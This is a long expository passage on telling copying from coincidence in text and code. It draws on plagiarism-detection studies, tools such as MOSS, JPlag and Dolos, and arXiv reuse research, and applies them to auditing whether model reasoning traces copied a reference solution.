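LaTeX markup lengthens conventional formulas. The quadratic formula, for example, is written `x = \frac{-b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}`. If a detector counts each command, brace and symbol as a token, the formula has 22 tokens, and two solutions that write it this way share ten 13-grams from the formula alone.

In *WirelessMathBench-XL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure how often technical text matches without a direct source. They built a benchmark from research papers on wireless communication and searched for its problems in a large collection of arXiv papers dated up to March 2023. They flagged a problem if it shared even one n-gram with the collection. Some of the problems came from papers dated after the collection ended, so they could not match their own source.

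| Length of shared run | Flagged, source paper newer than the collection | Flagged, source paper older |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.5% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Nearly two thirds of the newer problems shared a run of eight with some earlier paper. Problems with an older source did so only about 1.2 times as often, so a match of that length is almost no evidence about where a problem came from. For runs of 13, the factor is 1.8, but that figure is based on about a dozen flagged problems with older sources.

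Li and colleagues caution that some matches in newer papers could have a real source in a related earlier paper, so the rate for those papers isn't purely a false-positive rate. A collection of this size also offers billions of chances for a match, while an auditor compares a trace with one reference solution. But the trace and the reference solve the same problem, which makes each formula much more likely to recur.

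Shared notation can also cause false positives when plagiarism detectors compare formulas. In *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents*, Meuschke, Stange and colleagues (2019) compared the letters that papers use in their mathematics, in a collection of 102,524 papers that included ten retracted for plagiarism and their sources. They ignored any pair that shared fewer than 20 letters, so that papers would not match merely because both used x and y. To estimate how much similarity arises by chance, they scored a million random pairs, leaving out pairs with a common author or a citation between them. They then read the highest-scoring pairs and set each threshold at the score of the first pair whose topics were unrelated.

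| What the measure compares | Threshold from random pairs | Plagiarised papers that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| How often each letter occurs | 0.56 | 6 of 10 |
| Longest common subsequence of letters | 0.76 | 2 of 10 |
| Runs of five or more matching letters | 0.15 | 7 of 10 |
| Ordinary text, in runs of 16 characters | 0.06 | 9 of 10 |

Thus, 76 percent of the mathematical letters in one paper could appear in the same order in another paper on an unrelated topic, even though the two share hardly any text. These thresholds would also be too low for reasoning traces, because the pairs that scored above them by chance were on related topics, and a trace is always on the same topic as its reference solution.

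Meuschke and colleagues next searched the whole collection for unknown cases of plagiarism and examined the ten top-ranked pairs. Two were plagiarism cases they already knew, and one was a new suspicious case. Five were legitimate reuse with a citation that the software had failed to recognise. The other two were false positives. In one pair, both papers listed combinations of the letters a, b and c, and in the other, both contained long runs of p and q in unrelated formulas.

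The false positives arise because papers that use few different letters can easily match by chance. If two papers use only p and q, equally often and in random order, five consecutive letters match with a probability of 1 in 32. With 70 equally common letters, the average per paper in the collection, the probability would be about 1 in 1.7 billion. A school algebra problem with two unknowns is much closer to the first case. Meuschke and colleagues planned to compare individual formulas instead, so that a matching run could not span unrelated formulas.

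Matching letters also misses much real reuse. Satpute and colleagues had mathematicians mark the reused passages in 122 pairs of papers that experts suspected of plagiarism. About 46 percent of the passages changed the presentation, for example by writing g(x) for f(x). On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the common-subsequence measure scored 0.00, the measure based on runs of letters scored 0.04, and the best method of any kind scored 0.16. Renaming all variables to a standard letter would help find such passages, but it would also reduce every problem to the small alphabet that causes false matches.

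### Unusual symbols

An unusual symbol can be better evidence of copying than an x, but not when the problem supplies it to everyone. For example, suppose a problem defines a new operation, a ⊛ b = ab + 3b, and requires the value of 4 ⊛ 5. The symbol ⊛ is rare in mathematics as a whole, but if 95 percent of blind traces repeat it, the likelihood ratio for finding it in a trace cannot exceed about 1.05. Its appearance in both the trace and the reference solution is therefore practically no evidence of copying.

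Suppose that the reference solution to the garden problem calls the width Ξ, and a trace does too. The problem statement gives no symbol for the width, and a solver who hadn't seen the reference would probably choose w or x. If one blind trace in 1,000 would use Ξ, and half of the traces copied from the reference would keep it, the likelihood ratio is 500, which would raise a 5 percent probability of copying to about 96 percent. The two cases differ in whether a writer without the reference solution had a reason to use the symbol.

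The hint detector in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* uses the same principle. Some of its hints are artificial equations that have no natural place in the solution, so it treats an exact copy of one in the trace as a sign that the model reproduced the hint.

Renaming variables destroys this evidence. In LaTeX, even lower-casing the text destroys it, because `\Xi` becomes `\xi`, the command for a different and more common letter. An auditor should therefore look for unusual symbols in the original texts.

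The symbol must also be unusual for the topic. If a problem gives the infinite sum that defines the Riemann zeta function, and both solutions use ζ(s) for it, that is just the standard notation. A model may also have seen the published solution with its Ξ in training. Blind traces of the same problem from the same model would help detect either case, since they would contain the symbol too.

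## Solutions with only one natural form

Two solutions can still match after an auditor removes the problem statement and discounts standard notation, because the writers may have had little choice in the rest of the solution too. A solution is canonical if most competent solvers, given the problem and the usual conventions, would write nearly the same thing. Solutions A and B, which both find the number by solving 3x + 5 = 20, are canonical.

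A solution can be canonical even if many alternatives exist, as long as few writers choose them. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, when 15 language models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of their 750 answers compared it to a river. If two of the answers use this metaphor, the likelihood ratio for copying over independent writing is at most 1/0.805, or about 1.24.

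### Method, order and wording

A solver chooses a method, an order for the steps and the words to describe them. A problem can allow many options for one of these choices and almost none for another.

"Solve x² + 6x + 5 = 0 by completing the square" specifies the method. Without that instruction, a solver could also factorise or use the quadratic formula. The order of the steps is often forced too. Here, (x + 3)² = 4 has to come before x + 3 = ±2. The wording is usually freer, since one solver might write "add 9 to both sides" and another might write only the next equation.

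Much of the wording in code consists of names and comments. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) defines two programs as algorithmically the same if one can become the other through changes that need no understanding of the code, such as renaming variables. In the paper's example, an algorithmically different program looks more like the original than one that is algorithmically the same.

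The chance that a solver who has not seen the reference solution will reproduce it is

P(match) = P(same method) × P(same order | same method) × P(same wording | same method and order).

If these probabilities are 90, 90 and 60 percent, about 49 percent of uncopied solutions will match, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 2. If they are 30, 50 and 10 percent, only 1.5 percent will match, and the ratio could be as high as 67.

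Most similarity scores do not separate method from wording. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems used the same approach. Correct solutions to the same problem typically shared about 61 percent of their words, including restated conditions, setup steps and the format of the answer. On the problems with the most overlap, two standard measures were much worse at distinguishing the same approach from a different one. Light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, made solutions with the same approach look less alike than solutions with different approaches, so an auditor has to read two solutions to determine whether they share a method.

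### A canonical function and a problem with several routes

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers.

```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

Most programmers would compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers with Euclid's algorithm, which keeps replacing the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b until the remainder is zero. The steps can hardly come in another order. Programmers can still choose between `while b` and `while b != 0`, or use recursion instead of a loop. But even a match of the whole function is weak evidence of copying, because so many people would write the same code independently.

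An unnecessary line would be stronger evidence of copying. Suppose the reference solution and the trace both begin with `if a < b: a, b = b, a`, which swaps the numbers if the first is smaller. The line doesn't affect the result, because the first pass of the loop would swap them anyway. If one blind trace in 50 includes it, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 50.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition problem as an example. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds a tower of 8, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible?

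One way to count the towers of 8 that can be built from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes is to put the leftover cube on top. Every tower of 8 then corresponds to exactly one tower of 9, so the answer is 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. Another is to count separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Suppose the reference solution and a trace both use the second method.

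| What the two texts share | How much choice the writer had | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, 1,260 | None, if the solution is correct | None |
| The split by leftover colour | At least one other method exists | Depends on how often blind traces use it |
| The numbers 280, 420 and 560 | Almost none after choosing the split | Almost none beyond the split |
| Cases in the order red, blue, green | The problem lists the colours this way | Very little |
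| Cases in the order green, red, blue | Five other orders exist | Some |
| The same long sentence explaining the split | Many wordings exist | Potentially strong |

Classifying solutions by strategy is too coarse for copy detection. GPT-5.4 solved the problem by counting all 6,561 ways to colour 8 cubes with three colours and subtracting those that use any colour too many times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues put this solution in the same family as the split by leftover colour, even though GPT-5.4's steps don't contain the numbers 280, 420 and 560.

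The collection by Yang, Zhang and colleagues has 80 competition problems and 217 strategies from human solvers, or about 2.7 per problem. Some problems have only one recorded solution, but a single published solution does not mean that no other exists. When the researchers asked four leading models for several strategies per problem, the models produced 50 valid ones that were missing from the human collection. They also missed many human strategies. On a subset of 20 problems, the best model produced only 39 of the 55 human strategies in three runs.

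### Student programs that match by coincidence

Canonical solutions are a common problem for copy detection in programming courses. *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs* (Pang and Vahid, 2023) describes an introductory C++ course at the University of California, Riverside, where a similarity checker based on MOSS scores each pair of programs from 0 to 10. In Pang and Vahid's experience, a score above 9 may indicate copying, but in the early weeks of the course too many pairs scored above 9 to be worth checking. One exercise asked students to count down from a number until its two digits were the same, so that 46 gives 46, 45, 44. In a class of roughly 300 students, 490 pairs scored above 9 on this exercise.

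One exercise needs little more than a loop that prints a number and subtracts one. In Pang and Vahid's example of three programs, student B copied from student A and student C worked alone, but both B and C scored 10 against A. In another exercise, students had to count the characters in a text, excluding periods, exclamation marks and question marks. Nearly all tested for the three marks in that order because the instructions listed them that way.

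Pang and Vahid then changed five exercises to give students more choices without making the work much harder. The countdown program now also had to print the distance between the first and last numbers, which a student can get by subtracting or by counting the passes through the loop. Two students who worked independently and made different choices scored 8.8 instead of 10. In the punctuation exercise, the new instructions mentioned only "end-of-sentence punctuation characters", and students tended to test for them in different orders.

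| Average over the five exercises | Original, winter 2022 | Changed, fall 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs scoring at least 9 | 687 | 135 |
| Students in at least one such pair | 65% | 22% |
| Mark | 98% | 96% |
| Time spent | 18 minutes | 31 minutes |

The paper's abstract gives 52 and 20 percent for the second row. Either way, the improvement is larger than it looks, because the class grew from 329 students to 539, so there were about 2.7 times as many possible pairs. Assuming every student submitted every exercise, the share of pairs that scored at least 9 fell from about 1.3 percent to 0.09 percent.

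Pang and Vahid do not know how many of the original 687 pairs were innocent. A straightforward copy would still match after the change, so if copying stayed equally common, at least four fifths of the original matches were coincidental. But copying may have become rarer, because the second class could also submit work up to a week late for a small penalty.

An auditor can't change the problems behind existing traces, but a developer who commissions new problems could make later audits easier by adding requirements like those of Pang and Vahid.

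Human reviewers also struggle with programs that have only one natural form. For *Towards a Dataset of Programming Contest Plagiarism in Java* (Slobodkin and Sadovnikov, 2023), Slobodkin reviewed 1,700 pairs of contest programs after software had removed the pairs that were clearly different. He labelled 251 pairs as copied and 660 as not copied, but could not decide on the other 789. Some code, such as the lines that read the input, is almost the same in every solution to a contest problem.

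A very small p-value may not be enough to distinguish copying from coincidence. In *Plagiarism deterrence for introductory programming*, Cohen, Martin and colleagues (2022) fitted a curve to the similarity between each student's program and its closest match in a class of 425. They used the curve to calculate how unlikely each match was for students working independently. Staff often could not tell whether nearly identical programs were a coincidence, even when the p-value was below one in 100,000. A class of 425 is far too small to check whether the curve is accurate for events that rare. Later in the course, when students' programs had become more sophisticated, staff acted on seven of 369 exam submissions. None of the seven students disputed the result, and two confessed.

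### How much source code is unique

Longer programs involve more choices, so they are less likely to match by coincidence. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) measured how quickly code becomes unique as length increases. Gabel and Su collected about 6,000 software projects with 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java. For several sequence lengths, they calculated how much of each project was covered by token sequences also found elsewhere in the collection. They excluded matches between duplicate files and between files with the same name, so that copies of whole files would not inflate the results.

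The table gives the median share per project, first for exact matches and then for matches found after Gabel and Su replaced variable and function names with standard ones.

| Length of run | C, exact | C, renamed | C++, exact | C++, renamed | Java, exact | Java, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% | 98.3% | 54.5% | 97.9% | 69.5% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% | 59.5% | 3.2% | 48.1% | 9.6% | 72.2% |
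| 35 tokens | 4.1% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Six tokens are about one line, so almost every line in a typical project also occurs somewhere else when names are ignored. At 20 tokens, or about three lines, ignoring names raises the median share of matching code in Java projects from 9.6 to 72.2 percent. A detector that renames variables therefore needs a much longer match as evidence of copying than one that keeps the original names. At 77 tokens and above, little code matches either way, and Gabel and Su think most of what does match was deliberately copied.

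An audit compares a trace with a single solution to the same problem, so neither these percentages nor the match rates for the wireless-communication problems are its false-positive rates.

### Text that a model can complete without having seen it

Language models can also reproduce text that they have not seen. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Given the first 25 tokens of each training document, the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages.

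Many passages survived because the data still contained near-copies. Liu and colleagues searched for the sources of a few randomly chosen passages and found near-copies of all of them. They also tried a much stricter filter that deleted any stretch of training text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage. The retrained model still completed about 1 percent of the passages, or roughly 1,500, including more simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

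The test included only passages that the first model had already completed, so the 40 percent figure is not the chance that a model will reproduce an arbitrary unseen text. Such passages often have standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with the model OLMo-2-1B, found that many were software licences and other boilerplate.

A model can recall a well-known solution only if it saw that solution, or something very close to it, in training, but it can produce canonical text it has never seen. For example, a model that has learned how Roman numerals work can continue XLI, XLII, XLIII without having seen that sequence. A model could write the greatest-common-divisor function from recall or from general knowledge of programming, and neither involves copying from the prompt.

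Human solutions are therefore not enough to estimate how often innocent matches occur, because they can show how often people converge on the same text but not how often a particular model recalls it from training.

Failing to find the reference solution in the training data may not rule out recall. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and trained existing models on many altered versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens in each version with random ones. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could then complete the original word for word, although a search of the training data for long runs of matching text would have found nothing.

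### How alike different models' solutions are

*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) suggests three reasons why different models write similar code: they train on overlapping data, they have similar architectures, and contest problems have few valid approaches. Only the third reason would make human solutions equally similar.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared human and model solutions to 1,000 contest problems using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct algorithms a set of solutions contains. Solutions that fell into five equally large groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, would score 5. The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied of 24 models scored 4.84, although each model had 50 attempts per problem, almost twice the number of human solutions. The score relies on an automatic measure of code similarity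 that agrees only moderately well with stronger models' judgments, but the gap is large. A lack of valid approaches therefore can't be the only reason models repeat themselves.

Part of the repetition is habit. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured how much one model's correct solutions to the same short Python exercise differed in structure, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average difference was only 0.051 on one set of exercises, but training the model to vary its solutions raised it to 0.286. The exercises evidently allowed other structures that the model had rarely used.

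Mathematics shows a similar pattern. Lee, Kim and colleagues selected problems with at least three distinct approaches, but 16 correct solutions by the model Qwen2.5-7B covered only 1.96 of them on average. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the average to 1.76.

The models that Jangra and Muresan tested also tended to take the approach more popular among humans, so combining solutions from all 24 of them gave less variety than prompting a single model well. A blind trace is therefore more likely to match a reference solution that takes the popular approach, so a match is better evidence of copying when the reference takes an unusual one.

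Different models agree more on content than on wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts, using ROUGE-L to measure similarity in wording and embeddings to measure similarity in overall meaning.

| Pair of answers | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 0.26 | 0.90 |
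| Different models, same prompt | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Random pair | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Mathematical solutions leave less room for variation than these prompts, so their ROUGE-L scores would probably be higher. An auditor should also expect more innocent overlap if the same model wrote both the reference solution and the trace than if a person or another model wrote the reference. This may matter more with newer models. Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, models became more consistent with themselves but less like one another on most measures.

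Models also make the same mistakes, which weakens the rule that a shared mistake is strong evidence of copying. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and programs by the same model did so even more often. Programs that failed different tests often failed for the same reason.

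Some mistakes are as natural as the correct solution. If a trace and its reference solution both fail to handle an empty list, the shared fault may not indicate copying, because many independent programs may have it too.

### The merger doctrine in copyright law

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. If an idea has only one or a few workable expressions, protecting them would in effect protect the idea, so courts leave them unprotected under the merger doctrine.

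The 2nd Circuit applied this reasoning to software in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). As Moumoula and colleagues explain, the court compared the two programs only after filtering out elements that efficiency or external constraints dictated. It decided that Altai's rewritten program did not infringe. The programmers who rewrote it had worked from a specification without reading the original code.

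An auditor who ignores canonical steps is doing something similar to applying the merger doctrine, but the doctrine determines what copyright protects, not whether someone copied. A programmer could admit to copying the greatest-common-divisor function and still not infringe. The same admission would be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether text in a trace was copied from its prompt.

Courts applying the merger doctrine need to know how many workable expressions exist, while auditors need to know how often solvers choose each one. The tower problem has several solutions, but if 95 percent of blind traces split the towers by leftover colour, a shared split is almost no evidence of copying. Conversely, a misprinted constant has no creative value for copyright to protect, but it may be the best evidence of copying in the trace.

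## Formatting boilerplate and template exclusion in plagiarism tools

Two solutions can share boilerplate, which is text that a format, template or convention requires or supplies, such as the licence notice at the top of a source file. This text has nothing to do with the problem they solve. Plagiarism tools ignore it in two main ways. The user can give the tool an exclusion list of passages to ignore when it counts matches, or the tool can apply a frequency cutoff and ignore any passage that occurs in more than a set number of texts.

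Exclusion lists work best for text that the teacher supplies. When a programming teacher hands out starter code for students to complete, nearly every submission will contain code that was copied with permission. Essays also match when a whole class fills in the same answer template. Turnitin therefore lets teachers upload the template, and recommends in *Excluding assignment templates* that they do so when they create the assignment.

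Other boilerplate comes from convention rather than a supplied template, such as the import lines at the top of a program, the loop that reads the input, or the sentence "the paper is organized as follows". A teacher would struggle to list all such text in advance, but a tool can find much of it by counting how many submissions contain the same text.

Simon, Karnalim and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Code Segments to Exclude from Code Similarity Detection*, examined student programs from their own institutions. The programs shared code because the compiler required it, because it was the intuitive way to do the task, because students had legitimately copied it from an outside source, or because someone who had contact with many students had suggested it. A loop that a tutor shows to 40 students is supplied text, but the teacher who writes the exclusion list may never hear about it.

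### How MOSS ignores supplied code

MOSS compares all the programs in a batch with one another. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe the method:

1. MOSS removes differences that should not matter, such as spacing and variable names.
2. It takes every run of k consecutive characters in what remains and converts each run into a number, called a hash. Two different runs almost never get the same hash.
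3. It slides a window across the hashes, w at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. These are the program's fingerprints.
4. It looks up which other programs contain each fingerprint, counts how many fingerprints each pair shares, and reports the pairs with the most.

Keeping only the smallest hashes saves a lot of space. On 500,000 web pages, with k = 50 and w = 100, Schleimer and colleagues kept about 2 percent of the hashes. Because the choice of fingerprint depends only on the text inside the window, two programs that share at least w + k − 1 consecutive characters always share a fingerprint.

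Take k = 5 and w = 4, and suppose a very short program has these ten hashes:

> 31, 12, 45, 27, 60, 9, 52, 38, 16, 71

The first window contains 31, 12, 45 and 27, so MOSS keeps 12. The second window also gives 12, the next four give 9, and the last gives 16. The program's fingerprints are 12, 9 and 16.

A teacher can supply starter code as a base file with the option `-b`. MOSS fingerprints the base file in the same way, marks those fingerprints, and discards every match with them. If the first eight characters of the example program are starter code, the base file has the hashes 31, 12, 45 and 27 and the single fingerprint 12. MOSS discards 12 and counts only 9 and 16.

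Fingerprint 9, however, is only partly the student's own work. It comes from characters 6 to 10, and the first three of those are starter code. Two students who type the same two characters after the starter code will share this fingerprint. Subtracting the statement of the garden problem left a similar fragment. The effect is small in a long program unless the starter code has many gaps for students to fill in, because each gap creates new runs of text at both edges.

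Schleimer and colleagues write that users have never reported a false positive, but they mean a hash collision, in which two different passages get the same number. Their statement doesn't cover real matches that have an innocent explanation. PlagCheck, a program that stores and analyses MOSS results, reproduces MOSS's own guidance that two programs may match because both use the same public library. The guidance advises users who see many unintended matches to put all the legitimately shared code in a base file and run the comparison again.

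Raising k doesn't replace a base file. In informal tests, Schleimer and colleagues found that each type of document had a value of k above which most matches were copies, while a slightly smaller k produced many obvious false positives. Raising k works for idioms because they are short. A block of starter code or a licence notice can run to hundreds of characters, so a k large enough to exclude it would also exclude most real copying.

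### The frequency cutoff

MOSS also has an `-m N` option that sets a frequency cutoff. If a passage appears in more than N programs, MOSS treats it as if it were in the base file. The default is 10. With `-m 2`, MOSS reports only passages that occur in exactly two programs, and with a very large number it reports everything. For assignments with short solutions, where many students will write similar code, the University of Waterloo's *Basics of Running Moss* suggests trying 3 or 4, which can still reveal copying among three or four students.

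Ignoring passages that occur more often than a set cutoff can remove many innocent matches while excluding only a few distinct passages. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that 82 percent of the fingerprints occurred once, 14 percent twice and 2 percent three times. One run of characters occurred 3,270 times. The most common runs came from menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive strings.

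The cutoff is a rough way to discard passages with a low likelihood ratio, meaning those that people often write without copying. But N is a number of programs, so its strictness depends on class size. Suppose N is ten and a fifth of students would write a certain passage independently. In a class of 40, about eight programs will contain it, and there is an 84 percent chance that no more than ten do, in which case MOSS will count the passage as a match. In a class of 400, about 80 programs will contain it, and MOSS will ignore it.

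A passage that only just falls within the default cutoff is much better evidence of copying in a large class than in a small one. If its frequency in the class is a fair estimate of how often people write it independently, the likelihood ratio is at most 40 when ten of 400 programs contain it, and at most 4 when ten of 40 do. Simon and colleagues note that the choice of cutoff can be somewhat arbitrary and depends heavily on the design of the assignment.

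### Base code in JPlag and Dolos

JPlag converts each program into tokens that describe its structure, such as the start of a loop or an assignment. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2000), in *JPlag*, explain how it compares two programs A and B. It finds the longest run of tokens that both contain, marks it as used, and repeats the search on the unmarked tokens until no run reaches a minimum length. The similarity is then

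sim(A, B) = 2 × matched tokens / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two programs in tokens.

JPlag's minimum match length keeps short boilerplate from matching by itself. In the report's sample Java program, five of the 12 tokens come from the class and main method that surround the code. Two unrelated programs would share those tokens, but the three at the start and the two at the end are runs too short to count alone. They can still lengthen a match with the code next to them. JPlag lets users change the minimum length, with the warning that a smaller value may cause more false positives.

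For longer supplied code, the user specifies a directory of base code with the `-bc` option. JPlag compares the base code with each submission and excludes the matching parts before comparing submissions with each other. The options listed for an older release do not include a frequency cutoff. Prechelt and colleagues wrote in 2000 that MOSS, unlike JPlag, could automatically ignore code that occurs in almost every submission.

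Dolos, an open-source tool that selects fingerprints with the same window method as MOSS, gained both template-based and frequency-based exclusion in 2024. The developer rien (2024) describes an option for a template file in *Add ability to ignore template code* and fixes two cutoff options that previously had no effect. One cutoff is a number of files, and the other is a share of all files, which scales with class size.

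| Tool | Supplied code | Frequency cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS | Base file, `-b` | Number of programs, `-m`, 10 by default |
| JPlag | Base code directory, `-bc` | None in the older release |
| Dolos | Ignored file, `-i` | Number of files, `-m`, or share of files, `-M` |

The Dolos developers called the feature experimental and were not convinced by their first results. They tested it on one recent case of confirmed plagiarism, in which the copied programs were 79 percent similar. Stricter cutoffs lowered the scores, but the confirmed copies still topped the list when Dolos ignored everything found in more than 25 percent of files. The test did not measure whether the cutoff removed any false positives.

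### What happened when researchers removed contest templates

Programming contestants write boilerplate for fast input and popular algorithms before the contest, then paste it into every solution, often without using most of it. A base file is little help because each contestant may have a different template. For their collection of Java contest programs, Slobodkin and Sadovnikov removed the templates by hand and kept both versions. Ebrahim and Joy (2026) report in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* that removing the templates shortened the average program from 1,085 tokens to 589, so templates made up almost half of the original text.

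Slobodkin and Sadovnikov then tested six plagiarism detectors on both versions. They used 230 pairs of programs to choose each tool's settings and similarity threshold, and the other 681 to measure how well it worked. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that were copied) and recall (the share of copied pairs that were flagged) using the same F formula as ROUGE-L, with β = 1.5 to give recall more weight. They reasoned that a person will check every flag anyway, so missing a copy is worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows four of the tools, including BPlag, which compares how data moves through each program.

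| Tool | Precision, with and without templates | Recall, with and without | F, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolos | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.83 | 0.66, 0.79 |
| BPlag | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.87 | 0.55, 0.72 |
| JPlag | 0.66, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.80 |
| MOSS | 0.77, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.75 |

The gains for Dolos and BPlag are well outside the margins of error, but the small gains in F for JPlag and MOSS are not.

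Removing innocent matches helped Dolos and BPlag find more copies, and an example with JPlag's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose every program has a 500-token template and a 500-token solution. If one contestant copies another's whole solution but keeps a different template, the pair's similarity is 2 × 500 / 2,000, or 0.5. If two other contestants use the same public template and happen to share 100 tokens of input code, their similarity is 2 × 600 / 2,000, or 0.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the copy will also flag the innocent pair.

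Without the templates, the copied pair scores 1.0 and the innocent pair scores 0.2. The copied pair's score rises because unrelated templates no longer dilute the match, and the innocent pair's score falls because the shared template no longer counts as a match. Any threshold between these scores now separates the two pairs correctly.

The result also depends on whether the tool leaves the template out of the program length. If it ignored template matches but still divided by the full length, the copied pair would score 0.5 and the independent pair 0.1. The copied pair would rank higher, but a threshold of 0.6 chosen for template-free programs would miss it.

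A tool that gets better at separating copied pairs from innocent ones does not necessarily produce fewer false positives, because users can apply the improvement to finding more copies instead. If the 681 test pairs included copies at the same rate as the whole collection, about 188 pairs would have been copied and 493 would not. On that assumption, Dolos would have found about 122 copies with templates and 156 without, while its false positives stayed at roughly 60. JPlag would have found about 156 copies both times, but its false positives would have fallen from about 80 to 52. MOSS's false positives would have risen from about 40 to 78.

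Slobodkin and Sadovnikov chose new thresholds for the template-free version using a score that favours recall, which probably explains the increase for MOSS. An auditor who removes boilerplate to protect innocent writers has to choose the new threshold with that aim. These false-positive counts are much higher than a random sample of contest pairs would produce, because the researchers had already filtered out pairs that were plainly different.

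Ebrahim and Joy compared the two versions without choosing a threshold, by calculating how often a randomly chosen copied pair scores higher than a randomly chosen uncopied pair. Removing the templates raised this from 77.8 to 92.9 percent for JPlag and from 84.0 to 91.6 percent for Dolos. JPlag may have a slight advantage because Slobodkin and Sadovnikov used it when they built the collection.

Ebrahim and Joy's results also suggest that filtering by frequency can't replace removing templates by hand. They tested CrystalBLEU, a measure of overlap that drops the most frequent n-grams in a collection before comparing two programs. On the original programs, it ranked 77.0 percent of such pairs correctly, compared with 68.9 percent for ordinary n-gram matching. Removing the templates by hand raised CrystalBLEU's accuracy to 88.7 percent. Frequency filtering had therefore left many misleading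 matches in place, perhaps because a template that only a few contestants use is not frequent in the collection as a whole.

### Counting independent authors in arXiv papers

A passage can appear often because many people write it independently, or because a few people keep reusing it. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues (2007), in *Plagiarism Detection in arXiv*, tried to distinguish these cases in a collection of 284,834 research papers. They ignored a run of seven words only if it appeared in at least four papers with no authors in common.

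They found 429,258 such runs. The most widespread, "this work was supported in part by", appeared in 12,966 papers. Others described the layout of the paper, referred to terms in an equation or named an institution.

Suppose a physicist copies a paragraph from a colleague's paper and reuses it in ten papers of their own. The paragraph occurs in 11 papers, so a cutoff of four papers would discard it as boilerplate, but only two authors have used it. Counting independent authors instead of papers would keep the paragraph as evidence and still exclude a stock phrase used by hundreds of unconnected authors.

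The number of independent authors is also closer to what the likelihood ratio requires, which is the chance that someone would write the passage without copying it. Ten papers by the same physicist provide little evidence about that chance. Reasoning traces pose a similar problem when many come from one prompt, because they could all contain a passage copied from the prompt's hint.

After ignoring the common runs, Sorokina and colleagues found 17,621 pairs of papers that had no author in common but still had at least four similar sentences. They discarded pairs whose authors had written other papers together, and moved most pairs in which one paper named an author of the other to a secondary list. That left 677 suspect pairs. They examined the first 20 in detail, and 16 were clear cases of plagiarism.

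None of the four false positives came from a stock phrase. In one pair, the same author spelled his name two ways. In another, two workshop proceedings included the same article. The third pair quoted the same text by Einstein, and the fourth had similar reference lists.

The result of 16 out of 20 does not measure the effect of ignoring common phrases, because the authorship rules had removed 96 percent of the candidate pairs. The success rate for all 677 pairs may also be lower, because the first 20 were probably the pairs with the most overlap, while 318 of the 677 shared only the minimum of four similar sentences.

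Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, extended the work to about 757,000 papers and changed how they counted independent use. They ignored a run of seven words only if the papers containing it could be divided into at least four groups, with no author appearing in more than one group.

The two rules give different results when text spreads through a chain of collaborators. Suppose seven papers contain the same passage, and their authors are A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, E and F, F and G, and G and H. The first, third, fifth and seventh papers have no authors in common, so the passage counts as common under Sorokina and colleagues' rule. In Citron and Ginsparg's network, the other three papers connect these four into a single group, so the passage counts as one use.

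Ignoring the common runs removed only about 4 percent of the fingerprints that Citron and Ginsparg had stored. To reduce false positives that a list of phrases would miss, they also deleted the reference sections, tried to remove quotations, and left out papers by very large collaborations, whose long author lists look like reused text. Inserted figures can also cause false positives. When an author inserts a figure from another paper's PDF, the file can carry hidden text from around the original figure, and the software then finds a large overlap.

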